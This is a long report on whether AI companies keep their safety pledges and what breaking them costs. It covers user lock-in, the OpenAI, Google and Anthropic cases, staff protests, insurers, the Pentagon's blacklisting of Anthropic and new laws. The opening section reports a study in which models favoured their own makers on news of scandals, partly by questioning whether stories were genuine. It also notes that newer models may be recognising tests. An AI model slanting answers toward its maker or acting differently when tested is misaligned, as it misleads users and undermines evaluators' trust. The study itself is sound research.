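People who use AI assistants to follow the news may ask one about a scandal at the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether the answers favour the maker. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company. The stories came with 25 different requests, such as to summarise the article, judge whether it was fair, or say whether the user should boycott the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it.

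Finke and Casper measured how much a company's models favoured their own maker, after adjusting for the severity of each scandal and how favourable each model was to companies in general. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and a score of 1 would mean that the models always defended their maker and always condemned its competitors. Multiplying the score by four converts it into points on the five-point scale.

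| Maker | Favouritism score | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The scores for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are far too large to be due to chance. The other three scores are indistinguishable from zero. Finke and Casper registered their method publicly before running the main test, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

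Models sometimes showed favouritism by doubting the news. Anthropic's models appeared to question whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of those about other companies. But they were the only models that sometimes disclosed who had made them and advised the user to be sceptical. Because of its conflict of interest, one model refused to say whether to boycott Anthropic.

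Companies may have trained their models to protect them, or the models may favour their makers as a side effect of training on material that flatters the company. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the goal of protecting its maker by itself, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. At all four companies, the newest model tested showed the least favouritism. Favouritism may have fallen, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

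A difference of 0.14 points would be hard to notice in a single answer, and even xAI's 0.59 is moderate. But the same bias affects the answers everyone gets, and many of those people are the company's own customers, who could punish it by leaving. If the assistant persuades them that a story is exaggerated or that every company has such problems, they may never blame the company. The study did not test whether readers changed their minds. The requests also included the article or its headline, so the results do not show whether an assistant would omit the story from a summary of the day's news.

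Even worried users may not protect themselves if they don't know what a company does with their data. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, but whether they took steps to protect themselves depended more on whether they knew the company's policy on training with their data. The people who care most about privacy may be the ones who look up the policy, so telling others about it might have less effect than this result suggests.

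### How locked in AI users are

Network effects are much weaker for AI assistants than for social media, because a chatbot works just as well when the user's friends use a different one. Social pressure can keep people using AI, but it does not tie them to a particular company, since any good assistant will do.

Most users have already tried an alternative. In Zou's survey, four in five had used a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% had used at least two in the past six months, but its respondents came mainly from online technology forums, where enthusiasts are common. By contrast, Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which used app records, found that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of the year. Regular use meant opening the app at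 least five times in a month.

These figures can all be right, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Claude on a computer twice a month for help with code has two assistants in Zou's survey but only one in Apptopia's records. Between one in seven and two in five users probably have a second assistant they know well. If the Meta outage is a guide, these users are the most likely to leave after a scandal.

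People who download a rival's app often do not use their old one less. Apptopia compared the daily time people spent in each app during the 30 days before and after a download. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the other three combinations it studied, such as Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app. The cause of these changes is uncertain because Apptopia had no comparison group, and people may download a second chatbot when they have more work to do.

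An assistant's stored memory could make leaving harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who moves to a new assistant loses years of accumulated context and has to rebuild it. The loss would be greatest for people who have confided in a chatbot about their health or relationships. The paper is theoretical, and it predicts that the problem will shrink if users can take their histories with them. Several companies would have to make that easy, because most people will not bother with cumbersome downloads, a limit that *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges.

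AI agents may also make switching easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they can convert the data, test the connections and complete the switch without the user's help. If so, tedious work alone would no longer keep users locked in. Agents can't do much about habit, however. Of the user groups in Zou's survey, people who mainly used Claude gave habit the lowest rating as a reason for staying, and they still rated it 3.3 out of 5.

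Adding a second assistant is easier than giving up the first, because the user keeps the old history. The number of people who use several assistants is therefore weak support for Awan and colleagues' claim that switching costs are negligible. A company loses little when a distrustful customer tries a competitor but keeps paying for both.

At work, the employer decides whether to keep a product, not the individual user. Zou found that 20% of Microsoft Copilot users had a plan paid for by an employer or school, while 8% paid for their own. Among ChatGPT users, 7% had a plan paid for by an employer or school and 25% paid for their own. An employee who distrusts Microsoft can avoid Copilot where the job allows, but cannot cancel the employer's contract.

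Some employers can switch AI models fairly easily. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, examined business use of AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The leading models changed often, so customers were evidently willing to move when something better or cheaper appeared. A growing number of firms used several models, but most still relied mainly on one. Both services make switching easy, however, and a firm that has built an assistant into its email, documents and security systems would find it much harder.

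Some companies have a further advantage because their assistants come installed on phones. Among AI users, 73% of those with Android phones, which run Google's software, used Google's Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. PYMNTS attributes the gap mainly to default placement. People who buy Android phones may also like Google's products more, but the search experiment gives good reason to think placement matters.

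Defaults can also draw people away from the market leader. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports that between February and July 2026, the share of American consumers who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8 percentage points and Copilot's share rose by 3, while ChatGPT's fell by 5.9. Google and Microsoft can put their assistants in front of people who already use their other products, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* argues that OpenAI cannot match this. Better models and advertising may also have contributed. People can change assistants in large numbers for reasons unrelated to safety.

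AI companies can lose users more easily than Facebook could, because most users can start using a rival within minutes. The ChatGPT boycott showed that some will. Users usually stay because of habit, a default product or an employer's decision. The information an assistant has stored about them may become a more important reason as they use it for longer.

### When no rival is safer

Even users who can leave easily need a better alternative. In Zou's survey, 59% of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. Many people had never used Claude, and those who had may have preferred ChatGPT for other reasons.

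Experience with Claude seems to affect trust in it, as it did with Bing. Among people who had heard of Claude, 76% of users and 41% of non-users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. Zou concludes that users learn to trust Claude by using it. But part of the gap could exist because people who already trusted Anthropic were more likely to choose its product. The search experiment avoided that problem by offering the trial to randomly chosen people.

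Users who leave one leading company cannot switch to another with a clean record. Finke and Casper found damaging stories about all of them in two years of coverage in the *New York Times* and on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model rated how much each story could harm the company's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.0 for xAI, 5.0 for Meta, 3.9 for Google, 3.7 for OpenAI and 2.9 for Anthropic. These ratings reflect what journalists and forum users chose to discuss, so they are a poor measure of which company is safest, but most customers have little better to go on.

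If a laboratory skips a promised safety test and its rivals skip theirs too, a worried customer won't be any safer switching to a rival. The only other option is to stop using AI, which may put the customer at a disadvantage at work or at school. The share of business the laboratory loses (s in the promise-keeping inequality) will therefore be small even if every customer knows what happened and disapproves.

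Suppose a laboratory's trust-dependent profit is worth $1 billion today. It would lose 6% of that profit, or $60 million, by breaking a pledge that a good rival still kept, but only 1%, or $10 million, if no rival still kept it. Each laboratory that drops the pledge leaves the others' customers with fewer alternatives. The last one to keep it could then lose little by dropping it, unless it had attracted many customers by keeping the pledge when others did not.

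## What breaking AI safety pledges has cost

AI companies have broken or withdrawn enough safety pledges to allow a comparison of what followed. Four cases since 2023 differ in how well the public understood the pledge, how openly the company abandoned it, and whether any rival had pledged more.

### How well companies keep their pledges

Seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang and colleagues, splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. The researchers then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024.

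The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, and Apple came last with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company met every indicator. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) met only eight of a possible 15 indicators between them.

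A score of zero means that a company published too little evidence, but it may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. A high score doesn't show that the pledge made a difference, because companies would have tested their models to some extent without it. The White House set up no monitoring or penalties, so Apple, which scored 13%, faced no more official consequences than OpenAI, which scored 83%.

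The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Companies promised to publish a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls a frontier safety policy. An earlier version of that paper, from November 2025, reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not honoured the commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted such policies by March 2026. If all twelve had signed at Seoul, eight signatories still had not adopted one.

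That count may soon stop measuring voluntary compliance, because California has required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026. A company also counts as compliant if it publishes a policy, no matter how much it later weakens it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount would stay fixed even if OpenAI's computing power grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team was due five a year for four years. Once the company was using 200 units a year, those five would be 2.5% of the total.

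The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. After five US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise, Altman wrote that at least 20% of OpenAI's computing power would go to safety efforts across the whole company, which was a different promise because many kinds of work can count as safety.

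Leike moved to Anthropic, and other safety researchers left too. Users and investors showed no sign of minding. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 100 million in November 2023 to 200 million in August 2024. That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early in the year. The investors did make OpenAI promise to convert into a more conventional business within two years, and they could reclaim their money if it didn't.

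### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's pledge was much easier to understand. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses for which it would not build AI, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons. On 4 February 2025, it removed the list. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

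On the evening Google changed its AI principles, Alphabet also reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion on equipment in 2025. Its shares fell by about 7% the next day, but the financial news explains the fall much better than the change in principles does. Gemini's share of the chatbot app market kept growing over the following year. Human rights groups objected, as did some employees on internal message boards, but nothing on the scale of the 2018 protest followed.

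If anything, the government rewarded the change. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google might have won some of that work under its old principles, since not all military AI is for weapons. Still, a company that breaks this kind of pledge can gain a large new customer within months, and that gain is part of G in the promise-keeping inequality.

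### A safety report that came late

Under the White House commitments, Google had also promised to publish safety reports on its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but published no safety report until 16 April, and that report was only six pages long. Google said it had waited because the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier.

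Google published its report on a Gemini model three weeks after releasing the model, so nobody could use the report to judge whether the model was safe during those weeks. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the AI safety commitments it made in Seoul. Google denied it and faced no penalty. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose from about 350 million in March to 450 million in July. Alphabet's share price is not a useful measure of the delay's effect, because President Trump's tariff announcement on 2 April hit almost every American share during the same three weeks.

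### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of the kind later promised at Seoul. It set levels of ability at which models would require stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

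On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

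Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach levels at which the old policy implied they needed protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or making a similarly large sacrifice. That prospect also distorted the company's judgement, because it gave anyone assessing a model a reason to find that the model was still below the threshold.

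| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause, unless a rival is about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| Protection against theft by states | Expected at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
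| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Future safety work | Standards for each level of ability | Public goals that are not binding |
| Overall risk report | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic has met some of the new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The target was to match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. By April it had met two easier goals, which were to launch some research projects and complete an internal report. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important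 information, although a later version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request one.

The old policy had also become less strict before 2026. In 2024, Anthropic missed a three-month testing deadline by three days, disclosed the lapse, and extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, it activated its current safeguards and decided that their security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Each change had a technical justification, but together they show how a company can change its promises to fit its conduct.

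### The critics' reply

Many of the replies to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong were about what Anthropic had led people to believe. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Another argued that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. These critics said that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient should present it as a statement of current intentions.

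Karnofsky accepts part of this, writing in the post that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause and that Anthropic was responsible. But in the replies, Karnofsky was surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what to whom. Other commenters questioned the company's motives because its leaders stood to become very rich from a share sale. One wanted Anthropic to say publicly that competition was forcing it to abandon a safeguard, because that might have helped win support for regulation.

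Critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic judged that its latest model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The February assessment cannot have started the rewrite, since Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year, but Anthropic did relax the requirement just as it was about to apply.

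### What happened to Anthropic afterwards

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation twelve days before it changed its safety pledge. Four days after the change, Claude was the top free app in the US App Store because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The timing suggests that most of the new users either hadn't heard about the pledge or cared more about the dispute.

Neither event shows that the change did Anthropic no harm. The investors had committed their money before the announcement, although some may have known what was coming. Claude's downloads rose to 2.07 times their earlier level in two days, but the effect of a much larger story could easily have hidden a loss. If the broken pledge put off one in ten of the people who would otherwise have downloaded the app, downloads would have risen to 2.3 times their earlier level without it.

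Some readers may even have thought better of Anthropic after the change. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to threats from the Pentagon, which made the company look like a victim of pressure. But those threats concerned a different promise, Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost a government contract for keeping that promise in the same week that it dropped its safety pledge without any official penalty.

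Organised criticism came nine months later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, specifically cited the dropped promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). But the signatories' main complaint was that Anthropic was racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 people protested about that outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

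Investors ignored the statement at first, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. The statement is unlikely to have caused the later fall, because it was already public when the shares rose.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is at most a hint that investors will tolerate caution. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a 7% move was not unusual for them. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, so the rise may partly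 reflect relief that the company described no emergency.

### Why the punishment was weak

The simplest explanation is that few people knew what the companies had promised, but this cannot explain Google's case. Almost three quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, and presumably far fewer have read its policy than have an opinion of the company. Allocations of computing power and six-page safety reports are equally obscure. But Google's promise not to build weapons was easy to understand, and newspapers around the world reported its removal, yet Gemini kept gaining users.

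The wording of the pledges also gave each company a defence. OpenAI redefined the work that its 20% pledge covered, Google called its model experimental, and Anthropic's old policy contained an escape clause. As in the experiments on hypocrisy, vague or qualified promises are easier to forgive. This probably matters most to people who follow the details, because others never saw the wording.

None of the four breaches directly harmed a customer, and research on other industries suggests that companies lose little business in such cases. The ChatGPT boycott is a partial exception, but users who joined it could move to a company that had just refused the terms they objected to. When Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, Gemini users who wanted to avoid military suppliers had no leading rival to switch to. OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military uses, and Meta and Anthropic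 were offering their models to American defence agencies.

The same was true of Anthropic's promise to pause. No leading laboratory offered customers an unconditional promise to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

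The lack of a stricter rival is the best of the four explanations for why Google's case differed from the boycott. But that comparison rests on only two events, which also differed in other ways. Google changed a web page, while the boycott had a hated opponent and a week of dramatic news.

Even an ordinary reputational penalty might not have been enough to make Anthropic keep its pledge. At the British average of 2.31%, Anthropic would have lost $8.8 billion of its $380 billion value. A long pause would have cost it more if rivals had taken even 3% of that value.

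### Whether an open revision breaks a promise

Some people think Anthropic did nothing that deserved punishment. The company had always said it would revise the policy, published each new version with a list of changes, and announced the new rules before relying on them. Karnofsky argues that critics should judge a revision on its merits, because companies that fear being called dishonourable will keep rules that do not work.

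Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to a more favourable view. If Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little to the danger. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI laboratories, as saying he never had any faith in the policy. The reaction was mild partly because people who had never expected Anthropic to keep its promise had no trust to lose.

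The defence is convincing on honesty. Anthropic deceived nobody in February 2026, and OpenAI's researchers would have been better off with an open announcement than with repeated refusals. But a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise then, employees and customers cannot plan around it, even if the company gives notice. They also have less reason to rely on the promises that replace it.

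The November delay shows that Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. But six weeks is short compared with the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared, and Anthropic chose the delay's timing and length.

The revision also reduces the consequences of future misconduct. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn intense public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Now Anthropic could state in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and release the model without breaking its pledge.

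## Employees, business customers and governments as enforcers

Users rarely know what an AI company has promised, and each provides a tiny part of its revenue. Employees know far more and can be hard to replace. Business customers sign larger contracts and can ask for evidence, while governments can fine a company or stop it from selling its products. All three groups have put pressure on AI companies, and some of that pressure has worked against safety.

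### What staff protests achieved

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published the list of forbidden AI uses that it removed in 2025. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI and counts Maven among those the protesters won.

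Google gave up little revenue when it gave up Maven. The contract was worth at least $9 million, while Google's parent company had annual revenue of about $137 billion, although executives hoped the contract would lead to much larger deals. Google employees later protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply computing services to the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues point out that this contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. Google kept the contract, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices.

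AI laboratories depend heavily on a few hundred researchers, so their staff should have more power than Google's. OpenAI's employees used that power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board never cited safety as its reason, but the episode showed directors what could happen if they removed a popular chief executive. Many employees owned shares that they were about to sell at a high price. Staff who own shares lose money when a laboratory slows down, which gives them a reason to oppose caution.

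In the Pentagon dispute of early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI amended its own contract within days. The employees had a specific demand and a competitor's example to support it. But users were deleting ChatGPT that same weekend, so it is hard to say which group had more influence.

The largest staff protest of 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Maven letter, which asked one employer to drop one contract, it requested something no single employer could provide, so a company could agree with it without changing anything.

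Two prominent resignations followed. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

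Several things changed in the months after the letter:

- In September, Altman and Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- At the end of that month, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in safety tests.
- In November, Amodei proposed a law under which laboratories might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei set this out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and opposed a general pause.
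- On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay.

The companies have so far sacrificed nothing for the first and third of these. The other two did involve a sacrifice, but neither company said it was responding to its staff. There were also many reports of AI systems misbehaving in the summer of 2026, which would have worried managers even if nobody had signed a letter.

A researcher who resigns in protest can speak more freely but no longer sees the test results, and the company can hire someone less likely to object. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). The case for leaving is strongest if many people go at once and the laboratory can't replace them. A single resignation mainly raises the chance that outsiders will learn of a breach.

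### Where researchers choose to work

Career data can help show whether a reputation for safety attracts staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracked people's careers through their online profiles for its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse.

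That ratio exaggerates Anthropic's appeal, because OpenAI was larger and so had more people who could leave. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers and both companies lost the same proportion to each other, four people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. Anthropic's pay, its growth and the quality of its models may account for much of the rest. Google DeepMind, which had not promised to pause, kept almost as many of its recruits as Anthropic did.

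Still, the figures make it plausible that researchers prefer a laboratory they consider careful. If so, Anthropic risked losing some of that appeal in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. SignalFire's data end before then, so they cannot show whether it did. The most useful comparison would be the share of job offers that safety researchers accepted in the year before the change and in the year after it. Laboratories have those numbers but little reason to publish them.

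### What business customers ask for

Companies that buy AI say safety affects their choice. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 600 American managers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). They cited security and safety most often as a reason for switching models (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%).

The answer "security and safety" combines two different concerns. A bank would choose it whether it worried about its customers' data leaking or about a model helping terrorists, but it has a commercial reason to worry only about the first. Few businesses switch suppliers. In a later Menlo survey, from mid-2025, 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

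Contract terms show the same priorities. When businesses feared that AI-generated text or images might infringe copyright, the main suppliers began promising to defend them in court and pay any damages. Microsoft did so in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic followed within about four months. Customers quickly won this guarantee against a harm that would have fallen on them. A customer could also insist on a right to cancel if the supplier weakened its policy on dangerous capabilities, but it would gain little by cancelling if every other supplier had a similar policy.

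In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain because the company had kept a promise. Anthropic said in court filings that March that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about continuing to work together. Companies that sell to the Pentagon had an urgent reason to reconsider, because they could lose that business by using Anthropic's models.

### What insurers will cover

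An insurer pays claims against the companies it covers, so it has a reason to charge careless companies more, even when the victims are outsiders. This could correct the main weakness of reputational discipline, which is that customers may ignore harm to other people. If an AI laboratory's model helped criminals attack a hospital, the laboratory's customers might not care, but its insurer would if the hospital could sue.

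So far insurers have mostly reacted to AI as a whole. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. They feared that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply to careful and careless labs alike, so they don't give labs a reason to improve.

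Some specialist insurers do assess the product. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out if a chatbot performs much worse than it did when Armilla first tested it. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify. Armilla can refuse to insure a model it considers unreliable. Like the copyright guarantees, the cover mainly protects the business that uses the chatbot.

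The sums are also small for a leading laboratory. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. If an insurer charged a careful laboratory 3% of that amount each year and a careless one 5%, the careless one would pay an extra $6 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Insurance will influence decisions about safety only if laboratories need much more of it, which is one reason Trout wants to make it compulsory.

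### How the Pentagon punished a kept promise

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. After the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the designation as unprecedented. President Trump also banned the whole government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

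Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under each law go to a different court, and the results conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

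On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause a military operation to fail. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the decision covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. If both rulings stand, a defence company can use Claude to run its payroll but not to design a missile for the Pentagon.

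On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

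Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It is suing over those losses, so it has an incentive to estimate them on the high side. But even $2 billion would be almost 17 times the $120 million a year that Alberto calculated OpenAI might lose if 10 million users boycotted it. Anthropic also gained many new users during the dispute, so its net loss may be smaller.

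When a customer punishes a company for keeping a promise, it increases the gain from breaking that promise, which is G in the promise-keeping inequality. If dropping its limits would have saved Anthropic $2 billion, keeping them was profitable only if the trust it would have lost by dropping them was worth more than that. Anthropic kept them even with a share sale approaching. Its rivals have also learned from the case that a firm limit on military use can endanger a company's other contracts, which may make them less willing to promise one.

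The government was also lenient towards a company with a worse safety record. Within a week of antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, the Pentagon named xAI and Google among the four companies that would receive its new AI contracts.

Other governments have made xAI change its product. In January 2026, people were using Grok to create sexualised pictures of real women and children. Most of the victims were outsiders whose pictures other people had altered. X, the social network that hosts Grok, first limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reporters who tested the chatbot some weeks later could still produce some such images.

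### Laws that turn pledges into duties

Three laws now apply to promises that laboratories originally made voluntarily.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it makes enforceable | The company's own published safety policy, and honesty about it | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Duties to test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents |
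| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

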